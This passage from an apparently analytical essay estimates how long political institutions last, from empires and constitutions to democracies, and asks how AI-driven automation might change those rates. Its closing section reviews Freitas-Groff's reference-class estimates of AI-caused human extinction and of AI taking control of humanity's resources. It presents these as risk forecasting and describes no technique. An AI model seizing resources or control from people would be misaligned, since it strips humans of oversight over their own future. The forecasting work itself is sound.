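These decisions have a modest effect on the average. When Ciliberti removes the empires that lasted more than 1,500 years, his mean falls from 298 to 277 years. Taking Elam out of Arbesman's table lowers the mean from 215 to 196 years. Splitting Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires into 300-year pieces would lower his mean to about 270 years, but it would also leave no state in the sample that had lasted a thousand years. A forecaster who wants to know whether an order could last that long therefore has to rely on the cases that depend most on how researchers drew the boundaries.

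China shows how much the choice of unit matters:

- Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, looks at the reigns of emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. They ended at a constant rate, with half of them over within ten years.
- Dynasties rarely lasted more than about 300 years, according to Chi Xu, a member of Scheffer's team.
- The imperial system as a whole, if someone counted it as one entity despite its periods of division, lasted more than 2,100 years.

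Ciliberti counts each Chinese dynasty separately, as most histories of China do, but he doesn't divide Rome this way, though many families held the throne there too. Dynasties are probably the right unit for forecasting whether a particular group will hold on to power. China's imperial system may be a better precedent for whether the world will settle into some lasting kind of order, because it came back after each dynasty fell.

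It is also unclear whether dynasties become more likely to end as they age. Kemp mentions an earlier study of 22 dynasties that found a power-law distribution of lifetimes, in which the hazard falls with age and a few dynasties last extremely long. An upper limit of about 300 years would require the hazard to rise with age. Twenty-two cases are probably too few to show which pattern is right.

### Companies, constitutions and regimes

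Companies provide far more cases than states do. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and dead when it stopped. About half of the companies alive at any given time were gone a decade later, whatever their age or industry.

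The estimated half-life of companies depends on how the researchers treated those still operating when the data ended. It was about seven years when they excluded these companies, and between ten and twelve when they included them as having lasted at least until then. Excluding survivors makes every kind of institution look more fragile, because the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to be left out.

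Daepp and colleagues found fewer deaths among public companies in their first few years on the market than a constant hazard predicts. New American businesses, by contrast, close most often in their first year. The difference is probably due to when the counting starts. A company that goes public has usually survived its riskiest period already, and the share sale gives it fresh money. A forecaster estimating how long a new world order will last also has to choose a starting point. A government that has just seized power is more like a new business, but once it has defeated its rivals it is more like a newly listed company.

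Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of company "deaths", and bankruptcy for only 4.5%. A merger of two large companies counts as at least one death, even if they keep their factories and staff.

The constant hazard also fails for very old companies, even though it can describe the first few decades well. At about 10% a year, around 4,500 of 100 million companies should reach age 100, and none should reach 200. Several companies in Japan and Europe are more than 200 years old. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reportedly founded in 578, lasted until 2006.

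Constitutions might be closer to what people mean by a lasting order, since they set the rules under which governments change. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 of them in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The researchers estimated that more than half of all constitutions will not last twenty years, and in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* they put the median lifespan at nineteen years.

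By their definition, a constitution ends if a government suspends it, or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. This is clearer than most definitions of when a state ends, but it can give odd results. South Korea thoroughly revised its constitution through amendments, which don't count as an ending. Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

A country's constitution and its political order can also have very different lifetimes. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced Chile's 1980 constitution, which survived the return to democracy with large amendments. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian. A forecast of political change based on constitutions would have missed Chile's transition and predicted far too many transitions in the Dominican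 Republic.

The researchers found that constitutions are vulnerable to wars and other crises, and that an easier amendment procedure helps them survive. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that the yearly risk of replacement peaks at 27 in 1,000 at about age fifteen and falls to 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. Those rates look too low to fit the other findings, since half of constitutions would still be in force after 25 years even if the peak rate applied throughout. The rise and fall in risk is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, and it differs from both the flat curve for empires and Scheffer's plateau.

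Individual countries vary even more. Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, fitted a separate curve to the political regimes of each of 48 African countries. In about half, the risk of change rose to a peak and then fell. In others, it fell and then rose, rose throughout, or fell throughout. Autocracies and democracies lasted a little over ten years on average, and regimes that mixed the two lasted about five.

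A single country can't have had many regime changes since 1946, and each curve has three adjustable parameters, so the variety among the curves may be mostly noise, as later events suggest. Cherif and Barley, whose data stopped in 2008, gave Madagascar as an example of a stable country with falling risk, but it had a coup in 2009. They also described Libya as more stable than Zimbabwe, but Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, six years before Robert Mugabe's.

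Religions and universities would make a useful comparison, since some are older than any present government. The University of Bologna traces its origins to 1088. But a list of the oldest universities includes only survivors, so estimating a hazard rate would also require counting the universities that closed, as Elkins and colleagues did for constitutions.

### Rivals and shared disasters

Standard survival methods treat the end of each state as independent of the others, but states often fall together or because of one another. MOROS dates the collapse of the network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean to roughly 1177 BCE. Several endings in the data therefore come from one disaster, and they provide less evidence than the same number of endings in different centuries would.

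Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated how states affect each other's lifetimes. A state in his model takes land from a neighbour when it can field at least 20% more warriors. Once it can't expand any further, its warrior class keeps growing until there isn't enough wealth to support it, and a civil war splits the state in two. Each half has roughly half the original strength, so rivals can take its land, and one state's collapse can therefore lengthen another's life. Bennett reports that the model accounts for much of the number, size and duration of large states in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE.

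Constitutions have a similar problem. Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which share Hispaniola, account for about 7% of the constitutions counted. A sample of 792 constitutions or 324 states is therefore less informative than it looks, and the uncertainty around each estimate should be wider than the usual formulas give.

The records also combine different kinds of endings. Suppose states have a mean lifetime of 300 years and half of them fall to conquest. If conquest became impossible and nothing else changed, the hazard would halve and the mean lifetime would double to 600 years. Nobody can do this calculation properly with the existing data, because the large datasets don't record how most states ended. This matters for arguments that AI would remove some causes of collapse, since the benefit depends on how many states each cause ended.

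Another problem is that every state in the samples has had rivals, and none has governed the whole world, though states have become much larger over time. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) estimates the effective number of separate polities over five thousand years, a count that gives more weight to large ones. It fell from nearly a million to 24 when measured by land area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population.

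To explain why age might not protect an empire, Ciliberti compares empires to species that compete for the same resources. Each has to keep adapting just to hold its position, because its rivals are adapting too. A world government would have no rivals, so this explanation wouldn't apply to it, and there is little reason to assume that its hazard would be constant or close to 1 in 300.

### What the record can support

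A century is about the right time horizon for these data. The probabilities below assume a constant hazard rate, which is only a rough approximation for constitutions.

| Institution | Typical lifetime | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empires, Ciliberti | Mean 298 years | 85% | 71% |
| Empires, Arbesman | Mean 220 years | 80% | 63% |
| Constitutions, Elkins and colleagues | Median 19 years | 16% | 3% |
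| Public companies, Daepp and colleagues | Half-life about 10 years | 3% | 0.1% |

The two estimates for empires are close, despite very different samples and coding. The gap between empires and constitutions is much larger because an empire can survive a change of constitution. A forecast of whether "the political order" will last a century therefore depends on whether a new constitution would count as the end of it.

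For a new state run by people and surrounded by rivals, a forecaster could reasonably start with a 60–75% chance of surviving the first century. If Scheffer and colleagues are right about ageing, that chance should be somewhat higher for a new state than for one that is already 200 years old. Estimates for two or three centuries ahead are still usable but depend more on the choice of curve. At a thousand years, the estimate depends almost entirely on the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data, two of which Kemp considered too doubtful to include.

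These figures apply to a world after transformative AI only to the extent that people still run its institutions and those institutions still have rivals. Several competing human governments with very powerful AI tools might meet both conditions reasonably well, but a single world government run by AI systems would meet neither.

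## What earlier technological revolutions did to political systems

Most of the states in those samples ended before 1800, and few went through much technological change. A forecaster who expects AI to change a great deal might do better to look at what happened to governments during past technological revolutions.

The reference class includes the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and printing is a reasonable third case, although it changed daily life much less. Three cases are too few for a base rate, but they can show how long political effects took to arrive and whether people at the time could have guessed their direction.

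### Farming and the first states

People in the Near East began to farm around 12,000 years ago, but the first known state, around the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, formed only a little over 5,000 years ago. Foragers were too thinly spread and stored too little food to support a state. Farming removed both obstacles, and states later appeared in several farming regions that had little or no contact with each other. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel considers the causal link between farming and states very clear.

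Farming alone can't have been enough to produce states, since the first ones appeared thousands of years after it began. The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that cereals made the difference. Grain ripens at a known time and keeps well, so a tax collector can find it and carry it off. Roots and tubers can feed just as many people, but they are much harder to confiscate.

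Anthropologists disagree about what farming replaced. Christopher Boehm held that before about 12,000 years ago people lived in bands of equals and made decisions together. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki have since argued that many non-farming peoples lived in large, settled and unequal groups. If they are right, farming strengthened hierarchies that already existed in some places. Nobody can name a particular institution that survived the transition, because foragers left no written records. The individual states that arose after farming fell every few centuries, but the state as a form of organisation has spread for five thousand years without reversing.

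### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and by 1500 more than 200 European towns had presses. Martin Luther began his protest against the Church in 1517. The economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Rich, literate cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press, which makes his estimate fairly good evidence for an event five centuries ago.

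The link from printing to political systems is weaker. Religious wars followed the Reformation, and some rulers, such as Henry VIII of England, took over their countries' churches. But the papacy and most monarchies survived, and the Holy Roman Empire, where Gutenberg worked, lasted until 1806. Historians also dispute how much the press did by itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that print was a cause of the Reformation and of modern science. Adrian Johns replied that printers and readers had to build trust in printed books over time, because the press alone did not create it.

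Chinese printers used woodblocks before 900 and movable type in the eleventh century, and the imperial system continued until 1912. This is some evidence against the view that printing undermines old regimes.

### Industry

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser charts six measures of change around industrialisation and gives the figures behind them. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850 and 6,539 by 2000. Global life expectancy may have moved by about five years over the pre-industrial period, and its peak then rose by about 36 years. Under 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800, and the share climbed steeply afterwards.

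Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that industrialisation caused these changes, but he thinks this is "quite plausibly wrong". His democracy figures for before 1800 are zero only because his source begins in 1800, though he is confident the true figures were close to zero. He set agriculture aside because there is too little data on how people lived then.

His list of catastrophes also bears on stability. He estimates that the Black Death, which left no lasting mark on his charts, killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5%. On this record, broad trends in human welfare withstood enormous shocks, then changed as technology changed. He would begin to worry seriously about lasting damage at a loss of 15% of the population, though he adds that a global authoritarian regime could do comparable harm with far fewer deaths.

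Democracy came late to the industrial world. According to Carles Boix's *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), only a few American states and Swiss cantons let all men vote in reasonably competitive elections before 1848. By 1914 about a fifth of independent states did, and only four let women vote on the same terms. The number of democracies rose to 28 after the First World War and fell to 13 by 1940. By the early 2000s, about 60% of countries were democracies.

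Boix argues that early industrialisation worked against democracy. The first factories replaced skilled artisans with unskilled labour and paid badly. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. With so much inequality and conflict, both landowners and factory owners opposed universal suffrage. Electricity and the assembly line later created demand for workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Average pay in the American car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. The rich were much less afraid of universal suffrage when the working class was large and fairly prosperous.

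A British forecaster in 1850 had some 90 years of industrialisation to learn from and would probably still have got the political outcome wrong. Only a small minority of adults could vote, and the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay had recently called universal suffrage incompatible with civilisation. Someone forecasting the politics of an AI-based economy today has much less evidence to learn from.

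Some existing institutions survived industrialisation, while others collapsed. Britain industrialised first and kept its monarchy, Parliament and established church. The United States still uses a constitution that took effect in 1789. The Chinese, Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all fell between 1912 and 1922, most of them during or just after the First World War. Industry made that war far more destructive, but historians give several other explanations for each collapse.

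### Why industry may have helped democracy

Theories of democratisation are proposed explanations of why a ruling class would give up power by letting ordinary people vote. Garfinkel relies mainly on the account by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In their view, elites resist democracy less when they expect voters' demands to harm them less, or when they see a greater threat of revolt.

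Industrialisation gave elites less to lose from democratic reform. Peasants can divide up an aristocrat's fields and go on farming them, but dividing up a car factory would probably wreck it, and the owner can threaten to build the next one somewhere else. Factory owners also gain from some policies voters like, such as public schools, because they need educated workers. Industrialisation also made refusing reform more dangerous, because workers in cities could gather in large crowds, governments depended on mass armies, and a strike in one place could disrupt a long supply chain.

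Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why elites might extend the vote when they could promise better treatment instead. Elites could break that promise once the unrest had passed, and extending the vote makes it harder for them to do so.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (Moritz von Knebel, 2026) reviews this account and several others. It cites the British prime minister Earl Grey, who reportedly said his electoral reform aimed to prevent "the necessity of revolution". But von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of wider suffrage, partly because democracy has little correlation with how well armed citizens are. He finds more support for the role of war. Governments needed willing soldiers and higher taxes, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars.

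In another theory, from Ben Ansell and David Samuels, the newly rich are the main actors. They argue that industrialists without political power wanted protection from the people who ran the state, and thought voters were less likely to take their wealth. None of these theories explains every case. As Garfinkel says, industrialisation does not explain why India is a long-standing democracy and China is not.

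If governments extended the vote because they needed workers and soldiers, AI that replaces both would remove that reason. If Ansell and Samuels are right, rich people outside government would still want protection from it after full automation. But they might settle for secure property rights and a parliament that represents only them, leaving everyone else without a vote.

### Garfinkel's forecast

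Garfinkel asks whether democracy will be any more common a thousand years from now than it was in the year 1000. He counts a state as a "proper" democracy if a large part of the population chooses its most important leaders, at least indirectly, in elections with roughly equal and accurately counted votes.

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some small states, most famously in ancient Greece, came close to proper democracy for a couple of hundred years. States with democratic features tended to lose them as they grew or fell under the influence of larger neighbours. A sensible person living a thousand years ago would not have predicted the recent rise of democracy.

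Two centuries of growth doesn't reassure him, because other trends lasted about that long and then reversed. European witch-hunting grew rapidly in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Some trends have lasted much longer. Christianity and Islam are still widespread, and Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years before stopping.

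Garfinkel argues that, if Acemoglu and Robinson are roughly right about the causes of democracy, developed countries are unlikely to lose the conditions that favour it by deindustrialising, but could lose them by automating everything. Once machines do all work better and more cheaply than people, strikes would no longer threaten elites. If machines can also fight wars and put down protests, revolts and refusals to serve would not threaten them either. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since many voters might depend on welfare payments and have good reason to demand a large share of the wealth. Schools and freedoms for ordinary people would no longer help the economy grow. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and full automation, with unusually good conditions for democracy.

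Garfinkel gives two reasons why automation might instead help democracy. If everyone becomes very rich, elites may care less about losing half of an enormous fortune. Governments could also automate vote counting and law enforcement in ways that make democratic institutions hard to subvert, although a dictator could protect a dictatorship in the same way. The whole argument assumes that people still make political decisions. Garfinkel thinks a different analysis is necessary if AI systems make them.

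He puts the probability at 65%, which he calls a "mostly made-up credence". People often quote his original figure of 4 in 5, which he gave in a footnote, but he wrote in a later correction to the post that it "feels too high". He predicts that if at least a million people exist in a thousand years and still largely govern themselves, a substantially smaller share of them will live in proper democracies than when he wrote, when the share was 10–50% depending on the definition.

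His revised figure is more optimistic than his historical examples. Suppose democracy had a constant chance of receding each year and never recovered. A 65% chance of decline within a thousand years would then imply a mean lifetime of about 950 years, and an 80% chance about 620. Greek democracy, by comparison, lasted a few centuries. Democracy could also recede and recover several times in a thousand years, so the figure is compatible with long periods of dictatorship even if democracy is common at the end.

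### Past states or past trends?

A reader of Garfinkel's post pointed out that it used two reference classes. Past states were rarely democratic, which suggests that democracy will decline, but past social trends that had already lasted two centuries might not suggest this. Garfinkel wrote that such trends "often" reverse, but that could be true even if only 5% of them did, provided there were enough trends. The reader suggested building a database of trends to see how many persist, and keeping the forecast closer to 50% until then.

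Garfinkel liked the idea, and nobody in the discussion knew of an existing database. He proposed starting with well-documented periods such as the late Roman Empire, when the rise of Christianity lasted but the rise of the sun god Sol Invictus did not. He also cautioned that historians may have ignored or never heard of short-lived trends. Leaving those out would make trends look more durable than they were, just as gaps in the survival records do for states.

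Another reader noted that autocracy becomes the exception if forecasters widen the class of past states to include foragers, who may have governed themselves by consensus for most of human existence. Forecasters could exclude foragers, who had no states, to get a closer match, but the same reasoning supports narrowing the class to industrialised states, many of which are democracies.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the five thousand years of autocracy mostly show what happens in farming societies. They are relevant to a fully automated world only if automation brings back similar incentives, so the forecast must rest mostly on the causal argument. If democracy is mainly a cultural wave, the old record matters more. Garfinkel, who makes a similar distinction, expects a cultural wave to recede. He thinks that if economics decides the matter, future changes are at best about as likely to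 help democracy as to harm it.

### How often established democracies fail

Rich, old democracies have hardly ever failed. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Daniel Treisman found that, apart from foreign occupations, no democracy had broken down with an income above about $26,000 per person, or after more than 52 years. He fitted survival models to past democracies, using factors such as income, economic growth, years of democracy and earlier breakdowns. Using the Polity dataset, he estimated that Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to stop being a democracy as the United States in 2018.

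The table shows Treisman's yearly hazard for a country like the United States, using four datasets that define democracy differently. The last two columns assume a constant hazard, which he does not claim.

| Dataset | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.0004 | 96% | 67% |
| V-Dem | 0.0007 | 93% | 50% |
| Freedom House ("free" status) | 0.006 | 55% | 0.2% |
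| Lexical Index | 0.0000002 | Over 99.99% | 99.98% |

Probability estimates for a thousand years ahead range from almost zero to almost certain. Treisman warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, and a forecaster should not use them much beyond a few decades. Even the classification of recent cases is disputed. Polity's researchers classified the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, a decision Treisman thinks broke their stated rules.

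His models did reasonably well on events outside the data used to fit them. Using data up to 1999 and only two variables, income and the state's administrative capacity, he predicted 22 breakdowns in the Polity data for 2000–2018, and there were 22. He predicted 19 in the V-Dem data, but there were 40. A version with more variables came closer, predicting 46.

Garfinkel's forecast is about people, and the number of democracies can also stay nearly the same while many people's political systems change. Brownlee and Miao note in *Why Democracies Survive* that the world had 116 electoral democracies at the start of the 2010s and 115 at the end. But by Treisman's count, nearly two billion people, mostly in India, live in countries that V-Dem reclassified from democracy to autocracy between 2000 and 2020, compared with 370 million in countries that moved the other way.

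A low hazard for existing democracies doesn't settle what share of the world will be democratic, because that also depends on how many new ones appear. Cheibub, Przeworski and colleagues (1996), in *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, counted 50 transitions to democracy and 40 to dictatorship in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. If each dictatorship has a yearly chance d of becoming a democracy, and each democracy has a yearly chance f of failing, the share of democracies eventually settles at

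d / (d + f)

With made-up values of 2% for d and 1.5% for f, the share is 57%. If automation meant that elites almost never conceded the vote, and d fell to 0.2%, the share would drift down to 12%. But if every democracy also became as secure as the United States in Treisman's Polity estimate, the share would settle at 83%, even with d still at 0.2%. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is mostly about how democracies begin, so Garfinkel's argument is stronger on whether new democracies will emerge than on whether existing ones will survive.

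Garfinkel accepted that democratic institutions tend to persist, but doubted that they could do so for centuries after the conditions that produced them had gone. Treisman suggests that development protects democracy because educated, well-connected citizens are hard to control. His data can't show whether Garfinkel's doubt is justified, because nobody has yet observed a country where income was very high and citizens' work was worth almost nothing.

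Oil states may be the closest precedent for an economy run by AI. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers, and the same might be true of a government whose economy is run by AI. Treisman found that democracies with more oil and gas income broke down more often in the Freedom House data, but the other datasets showed no clear effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

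### What automation might do to existing democracies

Von Knebel's paper is more thorough than Garfinkel's on what keeps democracies going. He identifies three advantages democracies may have had over autocracies and asks whether AI would remove each.

- Economic performance: one study he cites found that democratisation raises income per person by about 20%. The evidence that democracies innovate more is mixed. If AI systems do most of the research, he sees no obvious reason for democracies to stay ahead.
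- War: democracies have won a disproportionate share of their wars, though perhaps because they choose which wars to fight more carefully. Autonomous weapons would make the loyalty of soldiers matter less.
- Decision-making: the Soviet Union struggled to process enough information to plan an economy centrally. An autocrat with advanced AI might not have that problem. Von Knebel thinks this is the advantage most likely to disappear.

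He also considers ways AI might help democracy. Economic growth has generally made democracies less likely to start declining. Cheap autonomous weapons might also spread beyond governments and make citizens dangerous to rulers again, though he notes that terrorists and criminals would get them too.

The paper surveys mechanisms and gives no probability. Von Knebel concentrates on transitions that elites led or agreed to, and mostly leaves out factors such as democratic neighbours and experience of political pluralism. Automation would affect those factors least, so leaving them out probably makes democracy look more dependent on labour and armies than it is. He acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide much data. His review adds good reasons to expect the hazard to rise, but doesn't show by how much.

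He suggests that the most stable autocracies might be ones that keep their people comfortable, as the Gulf monarchies do. If so, the decline of democracy could start a long-lasting order.

### Growth and further upheaval

Some forecasters use the history of economic growth to estimate whether another revolution is coming. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of estimated world output as a sequence of three growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 900 years in farming and every six years in industry, and it grew by a factor of a few hundred within each mode. If the pattern continued, a new mode might begin within about a century, with output doubling in days or weeks. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, and the sequence contains only two transitions.

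David Roodman's model, the source of the projection of explosive growth that Karnofsky uses, has no separate modes. Leaving out its random shocks, the core of it is roughly

growth rate of output = a × (output)^b

where a and b are positive constants. A bigger economy supports more people and more research, which make it grow faster still. If b were 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large would grow twice as fast. Output in such a model becomes infinite at a finite date, and Roodman's median date was 2047. He knew this was physically impossible. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion led to a collapse. He concluded that the good fit to history suggests instability in the human system more than a destiny of endless growth.

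According to Hanson, AI might not be the last revolution, unless civilisation runs out of important things to invent. A political order that forms after AI could therefore soon face another upheaval.

Economic growth is weak evidence about whether governments last. Hanson's farming mode of growth lasted thousands of years, while states within it rose and fell. His industrial mode has included the British Parliament, the Third Reich and the Soviet Union. In Boix's account, technological progress first hindered democracy and later helped it, depending on whose labour it made valuable.

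Faster growth appears to protect democracies in the short term. In Treisman's Polity model, each extra percentage point of growth multiplies the hazard of breakdown by about 0.92. Extrapolating to an extra 30 points would cut the hazard to about a twelfth. That estimate is not credible, because growth that fast would involve changes that no democracy in the data has experienced. But a forecaster could easily get such a reassuring result from the same growth that Hanson and Roodman associate with upheaval.

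A forecaster who expects very fast growth also has to decide whether to measure time in years or by how much the world changes. At one doubling every two weeks, an economy would repeat the growth of the last two centuries within half a year. A mean institutional lifetime of 300 years could shrink to months if institutions fail because the world around them changes, but it might stay about the same if they fail because rulers die and each generation forgets why it accepted the old arrangements. Garfinkel raises a milder version of this problem. A trend that lasts two centuries during rapid change is more impressive than one that lasted two centuries in the ancient world, but future trends may also end sooner if change stays rapid. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel.

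### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades rather than suddenly. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption can be slow. For example, factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades.

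Current adoption figures give some support to both sides. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that self-reported use of generative AI reached 62% in May 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, which is very fast for a new technology. Nearly 90% of users used it every week, but only a quarter used it daily, or about 15% of everyone surveyed. Two surveys of use at work show a continued rise towards 50%, while another shows a decline.

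We can infer little about politics from figures like these. Garfinkel's argument depends on human labour losing nearly all its value, and workers can use chatbots every day and still be needed. He notes that partial automation has often raised demand for the jobs that machines couldn't do, which is how wages grew during two centuries of mechanisation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people could remain economically necessary for a long time, and the old incentives for democracy would weaken only slowly.

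In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people moved towards their view after being disappointed by a single model, GPT-5. They are right that one release is poor evidence about decades of social change, and this applies to impressive releases too. The blogger oliviahelens makes a better objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Even after a gradual start, machines could eventually replace human labour altogether, which no earlier technology did.

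A review in Jotwell predicted that people would misinterpret the word "normal", and a forecaster of political stability could easily make that mistake. Steam power and electricity were normal technologies too, and they helped bring about mass politics, industrial war and the end of several empires. Slow adoption mainly gives institutions more time to adjust. Britain extended the vote to all adults through five major Acts between 1832 and 1928, and kept its Parliament throughout. If the transition to advanced AI takes about as long, governments could adapt in the same piecemeal way, but if it takes only a few years, they might not have time to correct their mistakes.

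## A set of reference classes compiled for superhuman AI

People compiled the records of states, constitutions and democracies for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2023, Freitas-Groff instead looked for records that might apply to superhuman AGI. He collected dozens of base rates, sorted them into six classes, and used them to estimate how dangerous it might be. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before.

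His report won one of the two second prizes in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced the contest and asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if someone developed AGI by 2070. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners from the 135 submissions. The prize suggests that the judges found the exercise useful, but it does not show that they accepted its numbers.

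### Two outcomes and six classes

Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's available resources that AI comes to control. He calls the second outcome takeover. Extinction is narrower than existential risk because it leaves out cases where people survive but permanently lose control. Takeover is broader than existential risk because people might be better off with AI in control.

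His six classes treat AI as very different kinds of thing:

- More capable species: what humans did to large animals, and what introduced mammals did to island birds.
- Known extinction risks: asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons, nuclear war and others for which somebody has an estimate with some empirical basis.
- Governments and corporations: how much of the economy they control, on the theory that an organisation is a kind of superhuman intelligence.
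- Past inventions: how often a threatening invention caused extinction, or a promising one transformed the world.
- AI systems to date: reported accidents, and forecasts of how much work AI could automate.
- Product defects: recalls of cars, drugs and meat.

He makes each estimate for the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole lifetime of the AI. The table shows the fifty-year results. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary weighted average, and very small numbers affect the geometric mean much more.

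| Outcome | Class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | More capable species | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Extinction | Known extinction risks | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Extinction | Past inventions | 0.61–6.3% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Extinction | AI systems to date | 0–0.10% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Extinction | Product defects | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
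| Extinction | All classes | | 3.75% | 0.032% |
| AI control | More capable species | Near 0–50% | 5.99% | 0.014% |
| AI control | Governments and corporations | 4.7–50% | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| AI control | Past inventions | 1.25–17.8% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| AI control | AI systems to date | 34.3–69.3% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| AI control | All classes | | 15.7% | 25.8% |

In his summary, Freitas-Groff puts the prior for human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He puts the prior for AI control of resources between 5% and 60%, with averages from roughly 16% to 26%.

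The 2070 date is misleading because the tables cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, which would end in 2070 only if it had arrived in 2020. It is safer to read the figures as the risk over fifty years, assuming such AI is built at all. He also doesn't explain which inputs set the ends of his ranges. The 1 in 6 is close to what you get by taking one entry in his species data, the 67% of large-animal genera that died out as humans spread, and dividing it by four, the number of great ape genera.

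### What the species figures measure

The species class gets the most weight, and its inputs range from 67% to zero. As humans spread, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, 67% of large-animal genera died out. Freitas-Groff projects from mammals' current conservation status that about 16% of mammal species could be gone within a century. An introduced predator raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while the estimated effect of an introduced herbivore is zero.

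Large animals fared much worse where humans arrived suddenly. In the Americas and Australia, 62–80% died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. He treats this as a historical parallel to the worry that AI might improve very quickly. The parallel suggests that forecasters should consider how much time people will have to adapt, as well as how capable the AI will be.

The same point makes the fifty-year figure hard to calculate, because human expansion took tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff considers two clocks. On the biological clock, AI changes the world no faster than early humans did, so almost nothing happens in fifty years. The computational clock measures time by how much computing the newcomer has done. Using a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he finds that within fifty years AI would have done as much computing as all human brains had done by the time of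 the megafauna extinctions, with about a 25% chance of reaching that level within ten.

For control of resources, he gives each timescale half the weight, so the eventual share of 12% becomes 6% over fifty years. That figure is an average of a world where AI takes almost nothing in that time and one where it takes its full eventual share, so hardly anyone would expect 6% on either timescale.

"Control" is also hard to measure. Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated animals make up only 0.016% of all living matter by weight. A forecaster could defend either figure as humanity's share of control, though the first is about 3,000 times the second.

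### Inventions that did not kill everyone

Superhuman AI would be an invention, and no invention has yet caused human extinction. The list of dangerous inventions is too short to conclude from this that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids a zero estimate by starting from a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, which is Beta(0.5, 0.5).

Let p be the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. The prior gives each possible value of p a weight proportional to

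p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^(−0.5)

These weights are highest near 0 and near 1, and they average out at a 50% risk. Now suppose n threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction. If each carried the same independent risk p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by this gives

p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^(n − 0.5)

which is a Beta(0.5, n + 0.5) distribution. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so

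estimated risk = 0.5 / (n + 1)

In effect, the prior adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record, and the answer is above zero only because of that half-extinction.

Freitas-Groff starts from a timeline of historic inventions and counts them in three ways. He doesn't print the counts, but solving his formula for n recovers them. He also calculates the highest risk at which a record with no extinctions would still have at least a 1% chance, which is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). The same values of n reproduce both sets of figures, so they are almost certainly the ones he used.

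| How he counts | Implied n | Estimated risk | Risk at which the record has a 1% chance |
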